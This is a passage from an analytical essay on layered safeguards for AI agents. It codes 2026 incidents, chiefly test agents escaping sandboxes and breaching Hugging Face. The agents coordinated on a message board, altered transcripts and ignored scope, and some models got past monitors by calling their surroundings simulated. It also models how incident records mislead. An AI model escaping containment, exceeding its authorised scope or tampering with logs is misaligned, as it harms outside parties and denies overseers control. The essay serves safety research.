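| Replit | No, nothing should have changed during the freeze | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club | Only for the duplicates | Yes, with separate accounts |
| OpenClaw emails | No, the user wanted suggestions | Yes |
| Wallet transfer | Yes, but for a far smaller amount | Only if it includes a spending cap |
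| Cowork placeholders | Yes | No |
| Medicare portal | Yes, the research needed the web | Probably not |

Least privilege clearly covers three of the six incidents, or four if a spending cap counts. It would also cover the Kiro outage if Amazon is right and the agent did not need its access. The six are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the count can't be read as a rate.

Let φ(*a*) be the features of an action *a* that a permission rule can use, such as the tool and its arguments. Suppose *a* is harmful, the task requires a harmless action *b*, and φ(*a*) = φ(*b*). Any rule that blocks *a* then also blocks *b*, so the agent cannot finish the task.

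In Cowork's deletion, for example, the command and folder would be the same whether the original was deleted after a good copy or an empty one. A rule that also checked whether the file's contents were on the computer could separate the two cases, but whoever wrote it would have to know about placeholders. The wallet case is easier because every transfer already includes an amount, and someone can set a cap without knowing how the mistake came about.

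Where no practical rule can separate the two actions, the remaining remedies are better judgement by the model, a confirmation step or a way to undo the action. In the Cowork case, it would have been enough for the model to check whether the files were really there before deleting anything. For the Medicare agent, better judgement was probably the only remedy that would not have affected the research.

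Whether asking for confirmation prevents a mistake depends on what the person sees. Grigorev caught the first Terraform mistake from a long list of resources but missed the second about an hour later, when the agent described its command in general terms. A prompt that named the live course database would have given Grigorev a much better chance of catching it. Similarly, a wallet could show the transfer's value in dollars, and a file tool could warn that the copies contain no data.

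### Undoing the action

A rule that allows only reversible actions, such as moving files to the trash, works before the harm and is part of the permission system, while a backup works afterward and counts as recovery.

A backup helps only if the agent's mistake cannot destroy it too. Grigorev had nightly snapshots, but the command that deleted the database also deleted them. Grigorev paid for faster AWS support, which added about 10% to the bill, and began planning for a permanent loss. AWS's support team found a copy that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

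Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and earlier versions survive if something deletes the current one. Every night an automated job restores a backup into a new database and runs a query to check that it works. Agents may no longer run Terraform commands, which is the surest protection but means Grigorev has to run them instead.

Some actions cannot be undone. Once a stranger has read a confidential file, the disclosure is permanent, and the sender of a cryptocurrency transfer usually cannot recall it. The gym-booking assistant could not undo its removal of the other customer from the waiting list. A waiting period before large transfers would give some of the protection that being able to reverse them would, but it would slow payments.

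An undo also has to last until someone notices the problem. A user who looks for a lost document the next day can retrieve it from the trash, but a folder of old photographs might go unopened for years.

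## Agents that left their test environments in 2026

The Medicare agent entered a real government system while working on a harmless research task. In July and August 2026, three AI developers and a government institute disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. As in the Medicare case, nobody had tried to mislead the agents, but these testers had told them to break into something. Such a test is safe only if the agent attacks nothing except the practice target. Testers usually switch off the classifiers that would stop the agent from hacking, so only the model's judgement and the test's containment can confine the attack to that target.

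### The breach of Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret string called the flag. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. To install software, the agents used a shared internal service that stored packages and could fetch them from outside.

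The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other notes in the package service, and some reach the internet through it |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
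| 4–7 July | The service crashes under the agents' traffic. After a second alert, OpenAI rebuilds it, fixes the known flaws and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 9 July | Two agents gain control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Network controls block one of them, which then gets out through the package service |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and break into the company's production systems |
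| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19–21 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to stop the tests, connect its agents to the breach and disclose it |

This was realized harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. The action to code is their entry into those production systems on 11 July:

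| Layer | Status | What happened | Best product then available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absent | Hundreds of agents chose to join the attack | Unknown |
| Classifier | Disabled | OpenAI switched it off to measure full capability | Unknown |
| Permission system | Misconfigured | Many workloads shared one credential for the package service | Unknown |
| Sandbox | Circumvented | Agents gained control of the surrounding virtual machine | No |
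| Egress control | Circumvented | It blocked one agent, which then went through the package service | Yes |

OpenAI points out that its usual cyber classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym sessions as unsafe. But they would also have flagged the hacking that OpenAI wanted the agents to do, so they fail the condition that a control must still allow the assigned work. A classifier that blocked only attacks on targets outside the test might meet that condition.

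The first message board began when agents used the shared credential to write to the package service, which didn't require exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads before the July breach, but the agents found another way to leave messages. Separate credentials might therefore have prevented the coordination in May but not the attack in July.

Egress control was the last layer that could have prevented the incident. Agents reached the internet through the package service a day before any of them broke out of their virtual machines, so a stronger virtual machine would not have been enough. OpenAI could have filled the package store in advance and given it no live connection to the outside, a common setup for isolated systems. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, so the weakness was not entirely new.

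OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response to the alerts. Staff overruled the alert of 27 June, as the coding procedure defines the term. OpenAI took the service offline because of the second alert, but it treated the problem mainly as a set of software flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or grasp what it meant. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

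Hugging Face's defences should be recorded separately because the five layers describe the controls around an agent, not its victim's security. Some Hugging Face users had left credentials publicly exposed. The agents got in through flaws in the service that processes uploaded datasets, then used credentials they found there to enter other systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters. Some internal limits held, including one that denied a GPT-5.6 Sol agent wider access. Hugging Face also shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the agents to the breach.

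If the victim's defences counted as a sixth layer, the last-opportunity rule would attribute every successful attack to the victim, because those defences are always the last layer.

### What the agents did and wrote

OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They count roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

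The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw, and many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. After noting this, one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike the agents in the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues reviewed, these agents identified the problem and went ahead anyway. This is much clearer evidence of a failure at the model layer.

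Few agents held back. One declined to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six examples of an agent considering it. They found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was allowed, but they based this finding on a scan of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

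The two reports give different motives for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

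OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to tasks that may be impossible. Wang and colleagues also started with such tasks when they rebuilt the message-board step. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Longer runs may explain part of this, because agents keep working on tasks they can't solve, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. Giving the same agents solvable tasks and equally long runs would help to separate the effect of run length from the effect of the task being unsolvable.

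Training probably contributed too. OpenAI's review of the research model's training found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the expected tools were missing, and that some earned rewards for it. The agents that built the July message board had also trained during the weeks when the first board existed and a route to the internet was open. A containment failure in May may have helped cause a model failure in July, so the layers are not independent over time.

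The evidence calls for some caution. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it, and they caught it making errors. They also found that agents had altered parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts, but neither report explains this. The logs survived in all 44 incidents on METR's earlier list, but analysts may not be able to rely on that in future.

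### OpenAI's counterfactual claims

OpenAI argues that the safeguards around its released products, or its newer monitoring, would have prevented or caught the attack. It makes three claims that go beyond the cyber classifiers:

| Control | Claim | What OpenAI ran | In use before the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production software and system prompt | The tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall below 1% of the baseline | Preliminary experiments with an evaluation written after the incident | Yes, in products |
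| Automatic action reviewer | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested | Preliminary experiments on recorded sessions | Yes, in products |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | It would have paged staff more than a day before the breach | Not stated | Only in a narrower form |

OpenAI made all these assessments itself. The agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

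The 1% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs. If half of the baseline runs compromised infrastructure, the production setup's rate would have to be below 0.5%, and supporting that at the 95% confidence level would take about 765 runs without a compromise. If the baseline were 5%, it would take about 7,700. OpenAI also identifies the production software as Codex in one passage and ChatGPT in another, and does not name the model it tested. The company stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, and the outside investigators could not query it, so the experiments may have used a different model.

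Even a solid result might not apply to a run that lasts for days. Anthropic replayed a session in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A system prompt comes at the beginning of a run, and it would also have had to compete with messages from other agents. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. OpenAI doesn't say whether its new evaluation included a message board.

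The claim about the action reviewer is weak for a different reason, because a single missed action could have helped hundreds of agents. An agent can try something else after a refusal, and the agents in this incident shared their discoveries. One of them found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. OpenAI also reports no false alarm rate, and on a hacking benchmark a reviewer could catch most dangerous actions by objecting to nearly everything.

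Anthropic tested its own safeguards on three incidents and published the results. Claude Code's classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's, perhaps because that session looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. These uneven results suggest that OpenAI's success on one incident may not carry over to others.

Monitoring could plausibly have given more than a day's warning of the breach. The agents had reached the internet three days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems, and they often wrote plainly about what they were doing. A less candid model could be harder to catch. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed this reasoning from the monitor's input, the figure rose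 to about 50%.

Nobody acted on the alert of 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule may matter more than the monitor, because a warning is only useful if somebody acts on it.

Hindsight makes all three claims look stronger than they are. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it find this type of behaviour, so testing the new monitoring on the same incident partly measures how well its designers fitted it to that incident. It would be better to freeze the monitor, test it on incidents its designers have not seen, and count the false alarms in ordinary runs. The expanded monitoring was also not in place in July, so it is evidence only of what OpenAI could do next time.

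### Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. Each happened in an exercise that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left access open.

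In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's later assessment covers all four:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a record | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
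| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept arguing that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its own target had shut down | Decided that it was in a replica of the internet, but stopped when it recognised a real company |
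| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another party's systems after accidentally disabling its own target | Treated them as part of the exercise |

In the Opus 4.6 case, the model had tried to abandon the task eight times, but an error in the test software kept it running.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

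The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and show what they were capable of. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

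AISI's figures also allow a rough comparison of models in the same kind of test. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible to solve without going out of scope. But AISI reports that agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

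The four testers' incidents differ most in how the agents reached the internet:

| Tester | Route to the internet | Egress control | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got past the controls | Circumvented | An alert about other activity, after Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Misconfigured | A search of old transcripts |
| Meta | Left open by mistake | Misconfigured | Unknown |
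| AISI | Allowed deliberately | Absent | A general security alert, about three days after the behaviour began |

In every case, egress control was probably the last layer that could have prevented the incident. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the correct setting would have been enough to do so. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, so it could probably have used them here and still let agents fetch their tools. Only OpenAI's agents had to get past a working control.

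Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. That fits the Anthropic and AISI cases well, since neither organization was watching the runs closely enough to step in, but it fits OpenAI's less well because OpenAI had found the message board through monitoring two weeks before the breach.

### Misconfigured tests or misaligned models?

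Some experts see these incidents mainly as badly designed tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American. Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. Willison was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing and, with the classifiers also off, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, stresses what authority agents have and which actions need approval.

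Anthropic's prompts support this reading. Anthropic wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and did not specify which systems were off limits. A model that relies on such a prompt has some reason to treat everything it can reach as part of the test. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to check that each task has a solution.

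Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sees a problem with the models. Agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorised routes that looked useful, although the companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent this. On this view, the open connection only exposed a tendency that a sealed test would have hidden. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls taking such routes "genie behavior", a term that fits whether the incidents are attributed to the model or to the system around it.

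Anthropic came to place more of the blame for its incidents on its models. On 30 July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The full assessment again identified both faults and called the behaviour misaligned.

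Experiments with edited transcripts account for much of this change. Anthropic took the recorded sessions, changed one thing at a time and had the same model continue:

- Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from its session one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, its reasoning had clearly done so for about 1%.
- Just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan, stronger signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about as often as before.
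- A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.
- Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of unedited replays and in 67% when the company looked more obviously real. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

Misconfiguration seems the better explanation for Opus 4.7's behaviour, although the model was careless not to check. It treated the company as an authorised target and mostly stopped when it saw evidence that it wasn't. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse, since it could recognise such evidence and carried on anyway. OpenAI's agents are also harder to excuse, since many of them wrote that the attack was out of scope. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on real systems, so its case remains open.

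A single session can be a misleading guide to how a model behaves. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the internal research model, its most recent, had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been mostly luck. When the instructions offered an approved way to give up, the model always took it within four turns of finding its target gone. That small change to the test would probably have prevented the incident without any change to the model.

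Models also behave differently in the same test. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. In a separate simulation of ordinary coding and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The tendency therefore also appears in tests that don't ask for hacking, and developers can reduce it.

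The absolute rates are less reliable, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, whenever a Claude model did severe harm in the hacking simulation, it had correctly written that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating did so in 38% of runs. The result supports OpenAI's suspicion that flawed training contributed, though Anthropic tested its own models and not the one that led the real attack.

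As in the Kiro case, both readings can be true, but they lead to different fixes. Fixing only the environment makes tests safer, but the released model may have the same tendency. The January incident went unnoticed for seven months even with the connection open. Fixing only the model means relying on a decision that varied between replays of the same session. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack and other safeguards are running. That is plausible, but its pre-release tests did not predict these incidents.

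### Independent investigations

Anthropic changed its mind within two months, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine such incidents. METR had already described what an independent investigation of a model's tendencies could cover after an incident: what the agents did and why, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

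The Hugging Face investigation covered only part of what happened. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed scope excluded the broader pattern, the potential for worse behaviour, the role of training, and the company's safeguards and planned fixes. OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The company could also redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment from OpenAI, and their account of the agents' motives differs from the company's.

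Public reports still lack some details that matter for attribution. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions, but without the exact wording, outsiders cannot test whether a clearer boundary would have stopped the agents.

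Anthropic has given METR broader terms. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers all four incidents, transcripts from other dates, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. AISI also plans a review with METR, but the two were still settling its scope when AISI published its report.

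## What incident records imply for dividing effort

In most of the incidents coded above, containment was the last layer that could have stopped the harm. This pattern would justify developers and deployers putting most of their effort into containment only if the attributions are right, the recorded incidents are a fair guide to how well each layer works, and extra effort prevents the most harm at whichever layer analysts name most often.

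The first premise is shaky because the last-opportunity rule favours outer layers. The second is false because the records leave out nearly every case in which a control worked. The third would not follow from the first two even if both were true.

People can also use this inference to excuse a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter that the company sent to Congress and later walked back. According to Calvin, the letter described break-ins by Anthropic's models as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration was real, and fixing it would have prevented the break-ins, but neither fact means that the models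 played only a small part in them.

### The catches that nobody counts

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem at Columbia University. In the usual telling, officers wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most holes. Wald pointed out that those planes had survived their hits. Most planes hit in the engines had not come back, so the armour belonged where the returning planes had few holes.

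Incident records contain only failures, whereas Wald could examine only survivors. An action becomes an incident after every layer in its path has let it through, so every layer in the records has a 100% miss rate. A sandbox that stops 99 in 100 harmful actions looks the same there as one that stops 1 in 100. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry's counts to judge how well any control works.

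Incident records lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. One could count deployments, tasks or single actions, but the most useful unit is the hazardous situation, in which an agent's next step could plausibly do harm. Examples include an agent about to run tests against a shared database and an agent reading an email with planted instructions. Hazardous situations are hard to count because somebody has to recognise the hazard even when nothing went wrong.

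Anthropic's search of its own test and training runs is a rare case in which a company published the number of runs it searched, and the incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first search found an incident in about one run in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the flagged ones. The four known incidents amount to one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts, or one in 120 million overall.

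None of these figures is a rate per hazardous situation, because a transcript can contain a web address even when the agent was not close to reaching a real system. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 10 runs in 122 is closer to such a rate, because every agent in those runs had a hacking task and a working internet connection.

### Expected incidents

A simple model makes it easier to see what the records leave out. To keep it short, treat the permission system, sandbox and egress control as one containment layer. Then

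E = N × m₁ × m₂ × m₃,

where E is the expected number of incidents and N is the number of hazardous situations. The model's miss rate, m₁, is the share of those situations in which it chooses the harmful action. The classifier's miss rate, m₂, is the share of those harmful actions that it lets through, and m₃ is the share of the remainder that containment lets through. Each rate is conditional on the earlier misses, so m₃ describes only the actions that have already got past the model and the classifier.

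Suppose there are 10,000 hazardous situations and the miss rates are 5%, 40% and 50%:

| Layer | Cases reaching it | Miss rate | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10,000 | 5% | 9,500 | 500 |
| Classifier | 500 | 40% | 300 | 200 |
| Containment | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |

If a feasible containment control could have stopped each of 100 incidents, an analyst will correctly name containment as the last-opportunity layer in all of them. But halving the miss rate of the model, the classifier, or containment would leave 50 incidents in each case, so the attribution gives no reason to improve one layer rather than another.

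Counting catches would mislead in the other direction. The model made 9,500 of the 9,900 catches, partly because it came first. If containment had come first and still missed half of what reached it, it would have made 5,000 catches.

The right choice depends on what each reduction costs. If halving containment's misses cost $200,000 and halving the model's cost $1 million, containment would be the better investment. If the prices were reversed, the model would be the better investment, even though the incident records would be the same. In general, a planner should put each additional dollar into the layer where it removes the largest percentage of that layer's remaining misses.

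Improvements to the model and to containment have to be compared by the percentage of misses each removes, not by percentage points. A one-point cut in the model's miss rate, from 5% to 4%, prevents 20 incidents, while a one-point cut in containment's, from 50% to 49%, prevents 2. But the first cut removes a fifth of the model's misses and the second removes a fiftieth of containment's, so the first is probably much harder to achieve.

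Reducing N works just as well as reducing a miss rate. If half of the hazardous situations disappear, for example because toolmakers stop pointing test suites at live databases, the number of incidents also falls to 50.

### Extending a control and improving it

Incident records become much more informative when some deployments lack a control that others have. Suppose there are again 10,000 hazardous situations and a model that misses 5% of them, but this time there is no classifier, so all 500 harmful actions reach containment. A tenth of deployments have no containment, and in the rest, containment misses 1%. If hazards are equally common everywhere, the unprotected tenth has 50 incidents and the rest have 4.5 in total.

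| Change | Incidents without containment | Incidents with containment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4.5 | 54.5 |
| Halve the model's misses | 25 | 2.25 | About 27 |
| Halve containment's misses where it exists | 50 | 2.25 | About 52 |
| Extend containment to everyone | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Extending the existing containment to those who lack it is by far the most effective change. Improving it for those who already have it is the least effective, although both count as spending on containment. Once everyone has containment, halving either its miss rate or the model's prevents only 2.5 more incidents.

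If incident records included the status of each layer, an analyst could tell whether containment was missing or had been circumvented. Containment would be marked "absent" in 92% of the records. A count of last-opportunity layers would not be enough, because containment would rank first either way.

The 92% has to be compared with the share of all deployments that lacked containment. If that share were also 92%, the figure would suggest that containment does nothing. Epidemiologists make this kind of comparison in case-control studies, which compare how common an exposure is among people with and without a disease. Here, incidents correspond to patients and lack of containment to the exposure. The ratio of uncontained to contained is about 11 to 1 among incidents and 1 to 9 among deployments. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 100, which correctly implies that containment lets through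 one harmful action in 100.

Researchers could therefore estimate how well a control works from incident records and a survey of ordinary deployments, without logging every hazardous situation. The estimate would be wrong if hazards were more common in one group. For example, if deployers tend to contain the agents that do the riskiest work, and those agents meet twice as many hazards, the ratio falls to 50 and containment looks half as effective as it is. Differences in detection would also distort the estimate, since careful deployers are more likely to notice and report incidents.

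The coded cases offer a little evidence that extending existing controls could prevent harm. In the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions and in Anthropic's and Meta's tests, the harm could have been prevented by controls that already exist but that nobody had put in place. In EchoLeak and the breach of Hugging Face, something got past a control that was running. No survey shows how many comparable deployments lack the controls missing from the first group, so nobody can yet say how much harm extending them would prevent.

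### What changes the sum

Layers tend to fail on the same cases, so changing one layer's miss rate often changes the others, which the examples assume stay fixed. Suppose that 90% of hazardous situations are easy and 10% are hard, and that the model misses 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones. A classifier built on a similar model has the same two rates. Tested separately, each layer misses 5% overall, and multiplying the two overall rates gives 25 incidents per 10,000 situations. The true number is 169, almost all of them in hard situations.

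The classifier misses 34% of the actions that reach it, not 5%. Training the model to eliminate all its easy misses would remove 90 of its 500 misses but prevent only about one incident, because the classifier was already catching nearly all of those 90.

Layers can also share a weakness without sharing a model, as they did when Replit kept test and live data in one database.

Containment may also weaken as agents become more capable, and the Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that this can happen. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 10%, the fully contained example would go from 5 incidents to 50, almost as many as it started with. Some controls should weaken less than others. A resourceful agent can try many ways around a filter that recognises dangerous commands by their form, while an agent with no credential for a database has to find one first. Even withholding credentials isn't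 a guarantee, since OpenAI's agents found some that other people had left exposed.

Rare, severe harms can matter more than everything else in a catalogue. If 99 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $100 million, the last accounts for 99% of the loss, and a sensible planner would look mainly at what caused it. But the catalogue might not contain such a case. Even if 1,000 incidents were a random sample and none of them cost $100 million, the true share of incidents that costly could still be almost 0.4%, which would add about $380,000 to the average cost of an incident. The causes of the many small incidents may be a poor guide to those of the few large ones.

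Controls also interfere with useful work, and the rarer hazards are, the more interference there is for each incident prevented. Suppose one action in 1,000 is hazardous, so 10,000 hazardous situations occur among about 10 million ordinary actions. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as Claude Code's did in March 2026, would block about 40,000 of them. In the first example, removing the classifier would raise the number of incidents from 100 to 250, so the classifier prevents 150 incidents, with roughly 270 mistaken interruptions for each. That many interruptions would be worth accepting to avoid losing a customer database, but not a scratch file.

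The same trade-off applies to permissions. The Frontier Model Forum describes a possible refinement called adaptive least privilege, in which an agent gets each permission only for the task that needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. But much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and granting fresh permissions each time would hinder that work. The Forum lists this as an open research question.

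### Who pays and who benefits

A developer who improves a model protects every deployer who uses it, including those who have never thought about security, whereas a deployer who tightens a sandbox protects one organisation. If 1,000 companies use the same model, the total benefit of halving its miss rate is 1,000 times the benefit to any one of them, so it can be worth doing even if it is very expensive.

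This argument, though, is about who makes a control rather than which layer it belongs to. Replit's separate databases and Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak each protected customers who did nothing themselves. Containment that a vendor builds into a product and turns on by default spreads as widely as a better model does, but a setting that each deployer has to find and change doesn't. The Forum therefore recommends separate security guidance for each party, based on the layers that party controls.

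The Gordon–Loeb model, which the accounting researchers Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, deals with how much a single company should spend on security in total. Let v be the chance of a breach with no further spending, L the loss if it happens, and S(z, v) the chance that remains after the company spends z. The net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of S in which each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by less than the one before. They proved that in both families the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. Other researchers later found plausible forms of S for which the best amount exceeds that limit.

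Suppose each incident in the second example costs $10,000. The expected loss is then $545,000, and the 37% ceiling is about $200,000. But extending containment might be a single step that a company either takes or doesn't. If so, it would prevent $495,000 in losses and be worth any price below that. The ceiling depends on returns diminishing smoothly, which is a more natural assumption for training a model or tuning a classifier than for switching on a missing control.

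The formula also counts only the company's own losses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the damage fell on others. If half the harm in the example falls on outsiders, the company counts only $272,500 of it, and the ceiling drops to about $100,000. Companies in this position will tend to spend too little on every layer unless courts, insurers or customers make them pay for the rest.

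### When safety rests on limited capability

An agent can cause a catastrophe only if it is able to, acts in a way that would lead to one, and gets past whatever would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses these conditions separately. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment across all settings, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about. If the models do have severe, unknown misalignment across all settings, the report rates prevention as only "somewhat likely".

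METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

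The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues write that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

In the miss-rate model, this judgment is about N, the number of situations in which an agent could cause a catastrophe. N has been small so far, so catastrophes would have been rare whatever the miss rates were. The absence of disasters is therefore weak evidence that the model layer works and weak evidence that containment does. If more capable agents face 100 times as many such situations, the expected number of catastrophes rises 100-fold unless the layers improve.

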